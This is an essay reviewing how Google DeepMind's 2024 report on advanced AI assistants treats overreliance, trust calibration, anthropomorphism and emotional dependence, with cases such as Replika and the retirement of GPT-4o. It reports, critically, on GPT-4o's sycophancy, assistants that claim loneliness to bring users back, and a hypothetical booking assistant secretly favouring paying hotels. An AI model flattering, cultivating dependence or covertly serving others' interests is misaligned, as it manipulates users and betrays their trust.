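# Overreliance and Trust in Google DeepMind's "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" (2024)

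## The report and the research on trust before April 2024

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) is a book-length report on the moral questions that arise once software can plan and act for the people who use it. Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and Geoff Keeling share first authorship, with 54 other co-authors. Most worked at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, or at Google Research, and most of the others came from universities. Google DeepMind released the report on 19 April 2024. In a company post of the same title, Gabriel and Manzini (2024) called it one of the company's largest ethics foresight projects to date.

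Overreliance is one of the risks the report covers. It means depending on an assistant's advice or actions when the assistant's real abilities or aims do not justify it. The report has 20 chapters in six parts. None is titled "Overreliance", and most of the relevant material is in Part IV, on how people and assistants interact. Chapter 10 covers anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to things that are not human. Chapter 11 covers what makes a relationship between a user and an assistant appropriate, and chapter 12 covers trust. Chapter 20 concludes the report and collects its recommendations. Each chapter can be read on its own, but on this subject they draw heavily on one another, so anyone who reads only the chapter on trust will miss much of the argument.

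Gabriel and colleagues define an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. In their example, a user asks for an evening table at a restaurant. The assistant asks what food she likes and where she wants to eat, checks her calendar for clashes, searches the web, and offers options, then fills in and submits the booking form.

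Two features of the definition matter for trust. First, it defines an assistant by its function, meaning what its designers intend it to do, so an assistant that sends the wrong email still counts as a malfunctioning assistant. A definition by capability would have left such failures out. Second, it doesn't require an assistant to be good for its user or set any other moral condition, which leaves open whether any given assistant deserves trust. "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" also argues against treating an assistant as an extension of the user's mind, like a notebook that stands in for a failing memory, because an assistant has enough autonomy to act against the wishes of its user, its developer or society.

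### Method and limits

According to the report, the first products of this kind, including Google's Gemini models, Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi, appeared only in the second half of 2023. There was a sizeable older literature on how people use digital assistants, but very little research on how they live with fluent, general-purpose ones. Gabriel and colleagues chose not to wait for that research. They reason that by the time anyone knows a technology's effects for certain, it is probably too late to change much, an argument that goes back to David Collingridge in 1980.

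The writers call their approach "sociotechnical speculative ethics". It is speculative because many of the systems in question do not exist yet and have to be imagined, though the writers try to constrain their speculation with the best evidence about the present. It is sociotechnical because it covers the technology, how people behave with it and the institutions around it, rather than the model alone. Groups of specialists (ethicists, engineers, designers, social scientists) each investigated a topic, and outside experts gave feedback.

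"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" acknowledges that a forecast made at one point in time will miss risks that become clear later, and that a text written mainly by subject experts is likely to have blind spots. It says that experiments and participatory research, which involves the people a technology affects, would help clarify "many of the empirical conjectures" in the report. This is relevant to chapters 10 to 12, where predictions that some feature will lead people to trust an assistant too much often rest on an experiment with an older machine and an argument for why the effect should carry over.

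### Trust, reliance and calibration

The chapter on trust, by Manzini, Keeling, Nahema Marchal and Gabriel, starts from research on how people trust each other. People who trust someone accept a risk, because they expect a good outcome but could be let down, and they cannot fully monitor or control the other person. Trust is also specific to particular matters, so a patient may trust a doctor about a rash but not about a mortgage. The more evidence people have about what someone will do, the less they need to trust that person.

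Some philosophers distinguish sharply between trust and reliance. Relying on something means predicting its behaviour from its record and acting on that prediction, as most people do with lifts. Trust, on this view, involves expecting the other party to mean well or to honour a commitment. These philosophers conclude that a machine can be reliable but never trustworthy, because it has no motives and makes no commitments, and that talk of "trust in AI" is therefore a category error.

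Gabriel and colleagues use the word "trust" more broadly. They point out that ordinary speech already does so, and that people can experience their relationship with an assistant as one of trust even when they know it is not a moral agent. There is also a derived sense, in which trusting a product means trusting the people who built and tested it. They keep the philosophers' point that every assistant has a developer who may or may not deserve trust. The chapter's later distinction between competence trust (in what an assistant can do) and alignment trust (in the motives and commitments behind it) owes much to this point.

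Using "trust" broadly blurs the difference between an attitude and a behaviour. Someone can distrust an assistant and still follow its advice because they have no time to check it. The harm from overreliance comes from the behaviour.

"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" treats trust as well calibrated when it matches what the assistant can do. Suppose a woman has asked an assistant for train times every week for a year, and it has been right every time. Her trust in its train times is well calibrated. She then asks whether she needs a visa for a trip abroad, gets a confident no, and packs. If the assistant has no dependable source on immigration rules, extending her trust to the visa question is overreliance, even if the answer happens to be correct. Her brother, who copies out the timetable by hand because he will not believe a machine, is also miscalibrated because he trusts the assistant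 too little.

Chapter 12 treats too little trust as a serious problem. It cites research in which people distrusted AI systems that outperformed humans, and it treats missing out on benefits, from efficiency at work to emotional support, as a real loss. It also warns that undue trust can lead people to disclose too much about themselves, depend on an assistant where it is unsafe to do so, and become easier to manipulate. The aim is for people to trust assistants as much as is warranted, which in some cases means trusting them more than they do now.

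### Social rules applied to computers

The oldest finding that *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* builds on comes from the early 1990s, when Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, and his colleagues began testing whether people follow social rules when dealing with computers. In the best-known experiment, participants worked with a computer and then answered identical questions about its performance on the same computer, on another across the room, or with pencil and paper. Those who used the same computer gave significantly more positive answers, much as people soften their opinion of someone's work when that person asks for it directly. The pattern held in a follow-up with plainer, text-based machines.

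Nass (1992), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, a talk at Stanford, described "computer-sophisticated" subjects who still applied social rules to computers, such as the rule that praise from others is more valid than praise of oneself. The 1994 paper that Gabriel and colleagues cite added that people applied gender stereotypes to computers and readily saw them as agents, even though they knew they were dealing with machines. Nass and his colleagues went on to state the general principle that the social rules and dynamics between humans also apply between humans and computers.

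If that is right, telling users that they are talking to software will not by itself stop them from responding to it socially. But people risk nothing by rating a computer kindly, so the early experiments may not show how readily they would trust one with something important, such as their savings. Later researchers, including Gambino and colleagues (2020), also challenged the general principle, as chapter 10 acknowledges. They argued that people do not apply one social script to every device, but adjust how socially they behave to the human-like cues of each one. The response therefore depends partly on design, which makes designers partly responsible for it.

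### Following a faulty robot

Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues (2016) staged a fire in an experiment at Georgia Tech, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. The experiment came closer to overreliance in the full sense because the participants had reason to doubt the robot and, as far as they knew, something to lose.

According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them what the study was about. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down. The volunteers then filled in a survey and read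 a magazine article with the door closed, while the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke until the alarm went off. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit, with white arms pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in.

In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly a few minutes before. The team then tested other kinds of failure in small exploratory studies, with at most 16 of the 42 volunteers. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room that had no visible exit and was blocked by furniture. Most people still did not leave the way they had entered, and some, but not all, of them went where the robot pointed.

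It is less clear why the volunteers followed the robot, and only some of the proposed explanations amount to trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reported several of the researchers' ideas at the time. The volunteers may have guessed that they were in no real danger. They were young, and perhaps readier than most to trust technology. They may also have followed out of politeness, or because they thought that finishing the study required it. Georgia Tech's account adds that the robot may have become an authority figure under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust*, a psychological analysis of such cases, suggests that people in danger may shift responsibility onto the machine.

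The result was more surprising because earlier work had pointed the other way. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, and Robinette (2015) found a significant loss of trust after a single failure in a navigation task. Wagner, who worked on the 2016 experiment, thinks the difference lies in people's state of mind. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), he describes people in an emergency as tense, confused and pliable, and says that they react to a robot without considering how well it performs. He warns against assuming that laboratory results predict behaviour in a real fire. His warning could also apply in reverse, since behaviour in a mock fire may be a poor guide to how people act when they ask an assistant about a tax form.

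*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), which Wagner co-wrote, also found that most people will follow a robot in an apparent emergency. A smoke alarm went off around unsuspecting subjects, and a robot offered to lead them to a more distant, less familiar exit. The study tested 112 people under various conditions, and 95.28% of participants followed the robot. It compared individuals with groups and one robot design with another, so the evidence that people forgive a robot's recent failure still comes mainly from the 26 participants in the 2016 study.

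"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" cites the experiment briefly in chapter 12, as an example of how researchers measure trust by whether people accept a machine's advice and act on it. Strictly, this measures reliance, because a volunteer who follows the robot to be polite counts the same as one who trusts it.

### Cognitive and emotional trust

Chapter 12 distinguishes two kinds of trust that can lie behind a person's behaviour, drawing on the organisational psychologist Daniel McAllister's research on human relationships. Cognitive trust comes from judging how competent, responsible and dependable someone is, while emotional trust comes from feelings of closeness or comfort. Either can exist without the other, as when a person takes medical advice from a beloved uncle who has no medical expertise.

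"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" bases its account of what affects each kind of trust in AI chiefly on a 2020 review of experiments by Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley. The review sorts AI by how it appears to people into physical robots, virtual agents with a character or a face on a screen, and embedded AI, which works inside other software with no visible presence. Cognitive trust in robots starts low and rises as people work with them, much as trust often grows between humans. Cognitive trust in virtual and embedded AI starts high and falls. Glikson and Woolley think the likely reason is that people begin with expectations the system does not meet.

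Several things raise cognitive trust. People trust virtual and embedded systems more when they can see some of the system's logic, which also helps them adjust their expectations to its performance. They trust AI more readily with technical work such as data analysis than with tasks that require social or emotional intelligence. Their trust also rises when a system uses immediacy behaviours, which are socially oriented actions, such as a personalised reaction, that make an interaction feel closer.

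Emotional trust depends mainly on how human a system looks or acts. Even giving it a name can raise emotional trust. However, a robot that looks almost human may put people off, and a virtual agent that looks more capable than it is tends to lose trust over time. Immediacy behaviours, by contrast, are associated with higher emotional trust in every form of AI the researchers looked at, and a 2021 review by Rheu and colleagues found that they can make up for low reliability.

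The last of these results is the most worrying for overreliance. When people see how a system works, their trust rises along with their knowledge. A warm manner also raises trust, including cognitive trust, which is supposed to rest on an assessment of ability, but it gives people no information about whether the answers are right.

The falling curve for virtual agents looks more reassuring. A chat assistant on a phone resembles a virtual agent far more than it does a robot, so the evidence available in 2024 suggested that people would trust it too much at first and then correct themselves. That correction depends on users noticing the errors and acting on what they notice. In Georgia Tech's main experiment, half of the 26 participants had seen the robot perform badly minutes before they followed it. Their behaviour does not refute the review, which describes a general tendency across many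 studies, few of them involving emergencies, but it shows how far people can depart from that tendency.

Gabriel and colleagues caution that most of these studies took place in controlled environments and need further validation in real-world settings. Researchers can learn little from a short laboratory session about someone who has consulted the same assistant every day for a year. Glikson and Woolley published their review two years before ChatGPT, so the systems it covered were far less fluent than the assistants discussed in chapter 12.

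## The report on human-likeness, dependence and appropriate relationships

Glikson and Woolley's review linked a warm manner to greater trust. In chapter 10 of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Canfer Akbulut, Verena Rieser and their co-authors try to explain the causes and effects of that manner. They argue that certain features prompt people to see an assistant as human-like, and that this perception produces trust and emotional attachment, which in turn expose people to harm. In chapter 11, Manzini and colleagues ask what would make a long relationship with such a system unacceptable.

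### From cues to attachment

Chapter 10 contains a table that sorts anthropomorphic cues, the features that prompt people to see a system as human-like, into three groups. Self-referential cues are statements an assistant makes about itself as though it had a life, such as "I used to live in Shanghai when I was younger". Relational cues concern the user, as when an assistant calls the user its best friend, recalls a band the user likes, or claims to feel lonely when the user is away. Cues of outward appearance include names like Alexa, realistic voices, and the customisable avatars of Replika, a companion app made by the company Luka. Akbulut and colleagues stress that the table is an inventory and that a feature isn't harmful just because it is listed. Remembering the band is plainly useful, but it is harder to find a use for the claim of loneliness other than bringing the user back.

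Designers choose some of these cues, such as a name or a "typing" icon. Others come from the training text, so an assistant may seem human even if its developer never decided that it should. A language model learns by predicting the next word in text that people wrote, which includes descriptions of human experiences such as crying at films. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis by Gros and colleagues, who found that a fifth of the dialogues in commonly used training sources contain statements that would be anthropomorphic coming from a machine. Later training for helpfulness can add more human-like cues. Developers train most general-purpose chatbots to deny being human or sentient, but the denials sometimes fail.

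Users then come to see the assistant as human-like, largely involuntarily. Akbulut and colleagues adopt the theory that people guess at the inner workings of unfamiliar things by drawing on what they know best, which is other humans. Wanting company strengthens this tendency. In one experiment, people saw vaguely humanoid robots as markedly more human-like after researchers had made them more aware of their loneliness. Human-like cues may therefore have the strongest effect on those with the fewest other people to turn to.

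The evidence that these perceptions produce trust and attachment is more mixed. Voice assistants with realistic speech inspire more emotional trust than those with synthetic speech. Users who felt familiar with their voice assistant were reluctant to replace it with an equally capable one. Users of companion chatbots say they tell the chatbots things they would normally tell only a close friend. But people who already use and like a product may differ from everyone else, and their reports aren't enough to establish that the cues caused the attachment.

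Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tested part of this link with a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). In the trial, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. According to the MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, the team registered its plan in advance and measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

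The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice and topic affected these outcomes. The revised version, from October 2025, reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

A human-like voice is one of the cues in chapter 10's table, so this result counts against the simplest version of the chain, in which each added cue increases attachment. It doesn't rule out an effect of human-likeness in general, because every participant talked to a fluent chatbot, and Akbulut and colleagues regard natural language as a cue in itself. The finding about heavy users is harder to interpret. Heavy use may have made people lonelier and more dependent, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. Participants decided for themselves how much to use it, so randomisation can't distinguish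 between these explanations.

### Near-term harms and speculative ones

Akbulut and colleagues object to developers cultivating trust through a feeling of closeness, though not to trust that matches what an assistant can do. They list five harms that may follow in the near term. People who feel safe with an assistant may reveal private information that they can't take back. They may defer to its opinions, or to someone who exploits their attachment, which the writers think undermines autonomy even when nobody intended manipulation. They may feel betrayed when an assistant they saw as a friend produces nonsense. Some come to feel responsible for the assistant's "well-being" and check on it compulsively.

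Chapter 10 calls the remaining harm overreliance. Because an assistant seems sympathetic, a user assumes it is also competent, and confides a mental health crisis to it or asks it for medical, legal or financial advice. The assistant imitates a professional's approach well most of the time, but then fails at a bad moment.

Three further harms concern whole societies, and Akbulut and colleagues call them hypothetical. "Degradation" is the weakening of human ties as people come to prefer assistants. "Disorientation" might happen if each person's assistant said only pleasing things, so that people stopped trying to understand beliefs other than their own. "Dissatisfaction" might happen if people replaced human company with assistants and felt unfulfilled. Akbulut and colleagues say these risks cannot guide development on their own, but want developers to take them seriously as a precaution.

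Some later evidence bears on the first and third. The psychologists Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, people who felt emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and greater use predicted more isolation four months later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more use, but use did not predict a significant loss of connection.

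PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* describes a two-week experiment in which students texted daily with a randomly chosen peer, texted with a supportive chatbot named Sam, or kept a journal. Those who texted a peer became less lonely, but those who texted the chatbot did not. This fits the idea that artificial company fails to satisfy individuals, at least over two weeks, but an "epidemic" of dissatisfaction is still conjecture.

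### A minimal standard for relationships

Manzini and colleagues consider a relationship between a person and an assistant appropriate if it breaches none of a set of basic requirements. They chose this minimal standard over an ideal because users can reasonably disagree about what a good relationship looks like. They derive the requirements from four values in human relationships, drawing on medical ethics, virtue ethics and the ethics of care, and match each value to a risk. Since every assistant has a developer, most of the resulting demands apply to developers.

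The first value is benefit. A relationship is presumptively inappropriate if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits, though it need not always do good. The risk is direct physical or emotional harm, through bad advice or disturbing content. In 2023 a New Zealand supermarket's AI meal planner recommended a recipe for chlorine gas. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that such examples are anecdotal and often involve users trying to provoke a failure. They want developers to test models for toxic output and factual errors before release, study how readily users follow advice, and monitor the effects afterwards. They also want developers to reduce the likelihood of known harms "to a minimum", but concede in a footnote that this could mean either the lowest level that is technically feasible or the highest that is morally permissible, so a product could meet the first standard and still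 fail the second.

The second value is human flourishing, which means the chance to grow into the person one wants to be. The chapter quotes a Replika user who likes having a companion without baggage, attitude or family. Manzini and colleagues call such relationships "frictionless", following co-author Shannon Vallor. They worry that people who never encounter disagreement will stop questioning their own assumptions, and may come to expect the same ease from other humans.

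Developers can produce this effect on purpose by optimising for engagement, or by accident through sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI encountered sycophancy in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then its most widely used model. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company quickly went back to an earlier version after an update made the model fawn over users even when nothing called for agreement.

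The chapter mostly offers questions about this risk. How far should developers personalise assistants? Should pop-ups warn adults after long sessions, and should parents be able to set time limits? Should an assistant serve what users want now or their long-term interests? Flourishing is difficult to turn into a minimal requirement because it is close to the kind of positive ideal that Manzini and colleagues set out to avoid. They say that users need not want self-improvement from an assistant. If so, an adult who knowingly prefers a flattering companion has breached no requirement, and the complaint has to be against a developer who offers no alternative.

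The third value is autonomy, which is at risk when someone exploits a user's emotional dependence. Attachment to an assistant can be as harmless as a child's attachment to a toy. It becomes emotional dependence when parting with the assistant is emotionally difficult or impossible. In medicine, consent is valid only if a person is capable of deciding, sufficiently informed and free from control by others, and the chapter applies the same conditions here. Dependence threatens the last two, because someone afraid of losing a companion may not weigh the facts or feel able to refuse. The relationship is also unequal, since an assistant can exploit a user's emotions but has none for the user to appeal to.

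Manzini and colleagues make three recommendations here:

- Developers should not intentionally design assistants to create emotional dependence, for instance with messages that make users believe the assistant missed them. The rule should be stricter for children and lonely people.
- Developers and researchers should explore tests for dependence and ways to reduce it. Therapists, who combine friendliness with emotional distance, could serve as a model.
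- Researchers should work out how to obtain consent over time, because nobody can foresee on the first day what years with an assistant will do to their preferences.

Chapter 20 contains more concrete proposals. Developers "may consider" limiting first-person language and other signs of personhood, avoiding human-like images, and reminding users through the interface that an assistant is not a person. The suggested protections for vulnerable users are age restrictions, notifications after prolonged use, a "safe mode" that blocks high-risk topics, and continuous monitoring for harmful interactions. Such monitoring is hard to reconcile with the privacy concerns in chapter 10, because developers have to inspect intimate conversations to find the harmful ones. The report's safeguards also include telling users that the assistant is an AI and using cognitive forcing functions, which make users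 think for themselves first.

### Depending on a service that may end

The fourth value is care, which involves a commitment to meeting another's needs. The risk is material dependence, where leaving an assistant creates practical difficulties for the user. Manzini and colleagues imagine a visually impaired person who decides not to register for a healthcare programme that would help them get around cities, because an assistant already helps with this and they expect it to continue.

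If the assistant never gives a wrong direction, the user's trust in its navigation is well calibrated, and no accuracy test would reveal a problem. But the user may be wrong to trust the developer, who has made no commitment to keep the service running. If the service closes, the user loses the assistant and has no place in the programme. The developer may not know that this person turned down other help, which is why chapter 20 recommends research into how users depend on a product. Manzini and colleagues say that developers should take steps to limit the harm if they discontinue a service, listen to users' needs, and either work with experts in fields where they lack competence or stay out of those fields.

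"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" doesn't specify how much notice a developer should give or who should pay for a replacement. This is a serious gap because the report names market dynamics as one reason services end, and a company that is running out of money has little to spend on meeting a duty of care.

Akbulut and colleagues use Replika, Luka's companion app, as a real-world example. In early 2023 Luka discontinued some of its companions' features, which they describe as a safety measure that made previously affectionate companions respond coldly. Users said they were heartbroken, and one compared the result to a partner's lobotomy. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, summarises research finding that users experienced the removal of erotic role-play from the app as the death of their companion and a betrayal by the company. Luka was also under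 pressure from regulators. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the absence of age checks and replies that conflicted with the safeguards children and vulnerable people are entitled to.

Luka therefore caused the harm that chapter 11 describes by reducing the familiarity of its product, a change that might have followed from the advice in chapter 10. Akbulut and colleagues recommend explaining such changes openly and involving users in making a system less human-like. Either step would probably have made the change less painful, but would not have given users back what they had lost. This is a good reason to decide about affectionate features before release, when removing them hurts nobody.

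### Can human norms apply without reciprocity?

Chapter 11 draws on values in human relationships to reason about relationships between people and assistants. A footnote acknowledges that reciprocity, equality and mutual empathy may be impossible between a person and an assistant, in which case some of these inferences may fail. The chapter still treats the analogy as fruitful, but doesn't specify which inferences would hold.

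The values differ in how much reciprocity they need. Benefit needs none, since people can benefit from things that get nothing in return. The norms of consent come from medicine, where doctor and patient were never equals, and the duty of care likewise assumes that one side is more vulnerable. In both cases the duties can also pass to the developer, an organisation of people who can make and break commitments. Flourishing depends much more on a second party with a will of its own. Here the lack of reciprocity is a large part of the writers' complaint, so it doesn't defeat their argument.

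The professional analogy has a different weakness. A therapist knows each client and answers to a professional body, while an assistant's developer may have millions of users and owes many of its legal duties to shareholders. Manzini and colleagues claim only that the moral considerations behind professional norms "plausibly apply" to developers whose users depend on them for essential needs. That claim is reasonable, but it leaves no one to enforce the duties.

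### Dependence that nobody intended

The rule against intentionally creating dependence covers a message written to make a user feel missed, but not the same words when a model learned them from its training text. It also doesn't clearly cover a persona that a developer built to increase engagement, if dependence was a foreseeable but unintended side effect. Manzini and colleagues accept that dependence can arise unintentionally, and they call for testing to deal with such cases.

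Testing fills only part of the gap, because attachment takes time to form and pre-release tests are short. Even the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues found no clear difference between versions, although heavier users did worse. A developer with similar results could declare every version equally safe and still have a group of dependent users. Following heavy users after release would help to find them, but it wouldn't show whether the product caused their difficulties. Manzini and colleagues also set no level of dependence at which a developer would have to change or remove a feature, so a developer can run the test and record the result without acting on it.

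OpenAI's experience suggests that a company can easily miss this kind of attachment. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested, and within days OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the chief executive, Sam Altman, as "a bit surprised" and quotes his remark on how attached some people were to specific models. A ban on intended dependence would have done little to constrain a company that had not noticed its users' dependence.

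Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that carried the hashtag #keep4o in the nine days from 6 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described dependence on it for work. One person who used it as a creative partner called its removal without notice a huge blow to business. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a campaign hashtag, so the percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general. Of the 192 posts that described practical dependence, 93 also expressed attachment, so the report's categories of emotional and material dependence often overlapped for these users. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes comments from users in Japanese and English who mourned the old model's warmth in similar terms.

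Lai also found that posts about losing the freedom to choose a model tended to mention users' rights. Lai treats this only as an association, but it fits chapter 11's emphasis on autonomy, because people objected to the way OpenAI made the change as well as to the loss.

OpenAI handled the final retirement differently, announcing on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said it had restored the model because some users needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth, and that newer models now offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and developers could keep using it through OpenAI's programming interface for the time being.

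This was much closer to the care that Manzini and colleagues ask for, since users had two weeks' notice and a substitute was in place. More than 22,000 people still signed a petition against it, according to Gizmochina's *Over 22000 sign petition to save GPT 4o* (2026). Futurism's *Not Ready to Say Goodbye* quotes a user who called the model part of "my routine, my peace, my emotional balance". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) identifies the transition itself as one of the main themes in a much larger collection of posts from the campaign, including the notice period, the pace of retirement and the readiness of replacements.

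Whether OpenAI met its duty depends on how we read chapter 11, which is ambiguous. One passage refers to duties to "sustain and maintain" the functions that users need, but elsewhere the chapter calls only for developers to limit the harm when a service has to end. If limiting harm is enough, OpenAI did much of what it should have done, though two weeks is a short time for someone who has built a business or a daily routine around a model. A duty to maintain those functions would require a company to keep an old model running for a small minority, including users whose attachment the report regards as a risk to them. The new warmth controls raise a related problem because they ease the loss by offering people more of the quality they had become attached to.

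## The report on overreliance and well-calibrated trust

A user can rely too much on an assistant without feeling any affection for it. Someone who thinks of it as a better search engine can still file the wrong tax form on its advice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* discusses overreliance in three chapters, each about a different danger.

In chapter 10, Akbulut and colleagues consider sensitive subjects such as mental health, medicine, law and money. Their most serious case is a person in crisis who has no other support.

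In chapter 12, Manzini and colleagues worry about users relying on assistants for tasks they can't check. People who hand their finances to an assistant because they don't understand money will have trouble noticing a poor recommendation. Users may also overestimate an assistant because marketing and press coverage exaggerate what AI can do, people tend to see more autonomous systems as more competent, and language models produce believable text even when it is false. In a footnote, they add that users may lose skills they once had, which becomes a problem if the developer withdraws the assistant.

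In chapter 20, Gabriel and colleagues describe harms that develop more slowly. Users may follow an assistant's advice by default and give up responsibility for their own decisions. With less need to learn skills or think critically, they may also become less curious and feel less competent.

A person could be right to trust an assistant every time and still gradually forget how to do the work. The report therefore uses "overreliance" for two problems, accepting bad advice and losing skill. Better-calibrated trust would solve only the first, so loss of skill needs another remedy, such as an assistant that coaches its user, which chapter 20 lists among the technology's possible benefits.

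### The cost of trusting too little

Manzini and colleagues also worry about too little trust, and an invented example shows why. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user who accepts every answer ends up with 80 right. A suspicious user rejects all 20 wrong answers but also 40 of the right ones, and works out those 60 questions herself. If she gets half of them right, she finishes with 70 correct answers, ten fewer than the user who accepted everything.

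Ideally, a user would reject only the 20 wrong answers. If they then got half of those right without help, the total would rise to 90. But a user who knows only that the assistant is right 80% of the time can't pick out the wrong answers. If they rejected 20 at random, they would discard about 16 correct answers and finish with about 74. To calibrate their trust usefully, users need to know which answers to doubt, or at least on which subjects to doubt the assistant.

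These sums count every mistake as equally bad. If one of the 20 wrong answers is about a drug dose, the suspicious user may have chosen well.

Manzini and colleagues point out that people can also underestimate an assistant after an update. Someone used to an early version may not realise that the assistant can now make payments, imitate their voice on the phone or persuade them more effectively. Low expectations then leave the user off guard rather than careful.

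### Competence and alignment

A user also has to judge whose interests an assistant serves. In Chapter 12, Manzini and colleagues distinguish competence trust, the belief that an assistant can do its job, from alignment trust, the belief that it or its developer has the right motives and commitments towards the user. People can place either kind of trust in the assistant or in the developer, which gives four combinations. Manzini and colleagues also developed the scheme in a paper for the 2024 FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

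Their example is a user who regards an assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit her. In fact, its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. They don't take the example through all four combinations, but it is easy to do so if we assume that the company is technically capable:

| | The assistant | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Competence** | It finds real flights and books them without mistakes. Her trust is justified. | The company can keep her passport and card details safe. Her trust is justified. |
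| **Alignment** | It doesn't choose by her preferences alone. Her trust is misplaced. | The company has sold influence over her choices. Her trust is misplaced. |

Testing the assistant for errors would not expose the problem, because every booking goes through. To notice it, she would have to know which hotels the assistant left out. The assistant is also working as its developer intended. Manzini and colleagues contrast this with accidental misalignment. For example, a developer trains a medical assistant on a Reddit forum where laypeople discuss illness, and it gives convincing but unsafe advice that the developer never wanted.

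Misplaced alignment trust can start from a reasonable expectation. People who ask an assistant about their health may expect the commitment they would get from a doctor. The assistant's developer wants satisfied users but also has other goals that may conflict with theirs, and users can't easily find out what the product is optimised for.

Manzini and colleagues define competence trust as trust in an assistant's abilities, but they also call for appropriate competence trust in developers. The closest they come to explaining this is saying that users expect developers to be able to safeguard their information and support their interests.

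### Three levels of safeguards

Manzini and colleagues want safeguards in the design of the assistant, in the practices of the organisation behind it, and in governance by outsiders.

At the design level, developers should make sure that the assistant does what they intend, study which features give users a false impression of it, and keep monitoring it after release. These steps aren't enough, because large models can behave in ways that only an unusual request reveals, and developers can't imagine every use. Developers will also hold intimate information about their users, and no feature of the assistant can guarantee that developers will handle it properly.

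Organisations therefore have to show that they deserve trust. The recommended practices include internal review bodies, testing teams independent of the product teams, and public documents on what an assistant can and can't do. If a company makes precise claims that others can test, users have less need to take its word. A footnote includes the caveat that failing to disprove a claim doesn't make it true.

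Such practices also have limits. Companies may have good reasons to keep some information secret, and no company can deal alone with effects such as unemployment. A more serious problem is that a company gains in reputation as soon as it signs up to a set of principles, and loses little if it then ignores them. Regulators, auditors, standards bodies and civil society groups therefore have to check what companies do and give users a way to seek redress. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility for a mistake can be unclear when one company builds the underlying model and another builds the assistant.

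In the holiday example, the company could fix the design but doesn't want to. It could voluntarily publish its commercial arrangements, but that would weaken what it sells. Only an outside rule that requires disclosure or forbids paid placement would not depend on the company's goodwill.

Outsiders also matter because evidence replaces trust only for people who can assess it. Someone who can't judge financial advice is unlikely to understand much of a technical document about the model that gave it. Most users would have to trust whoever reads the evidence for them, so it matters a great deal whether the developer controls the auditors.

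### Is trust in a machine a category error?

The philosophers' objection that a machine has no motives and makes no commitments applies mainly to alignment trust. Manzini and colleagues still use "trust" broadly, but they agree with the critics that calling AI "trustworthy" can encourage people to see it as human-like, and that companies can use the word to look ethical with little effort.

Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, reject the broad usage. They repeat the familiar point that a machine can't take on an obligation, and add that it is absurd to think a machine might betray its user. They open with the example of a couple who sued Google after its Maps app led them into a dangerous neighbourhood, where attackers injured and robbed them. Navigation apps don't claim to protect anyone from crime, but users come to expect more of them than directions.

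Stamatiou and Karakonstantis then ask why people still talk about trust. A voice assistant performs so many functions through one simple interface that users struggle to say exactly what they are relying on it to do. Designers also make it sociable, and it tends to state its answers without indicating how certain they are. All of these would help to explain overreliance, whether one calls the users' attitude trust or reliance.

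The objection doesn't apply to trust in developers, but it raises a difficulty for alignment trust in assistants, which Manzini and colleagues describe as a belief that the assistant has good intentions and acts in the user's interests. They think it is a mistake to believe that an assistant can care about its user, so on their own view a belief in its good intentions can't be well calibrated. A belief about how it will act can be well calibrated, but that is a prediction about behaviour, which the sceptics would call reliance.

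### Telling users that they are dealing with AI

Akbulut and colleagues report a near-consensus that AI systems should tell people that they are AI. They think concealment is wrong in itself, because it leaves users to make decisions with incomplete information. They also expect disclosure to reduce overreliance, citing an experiment on public health messages.

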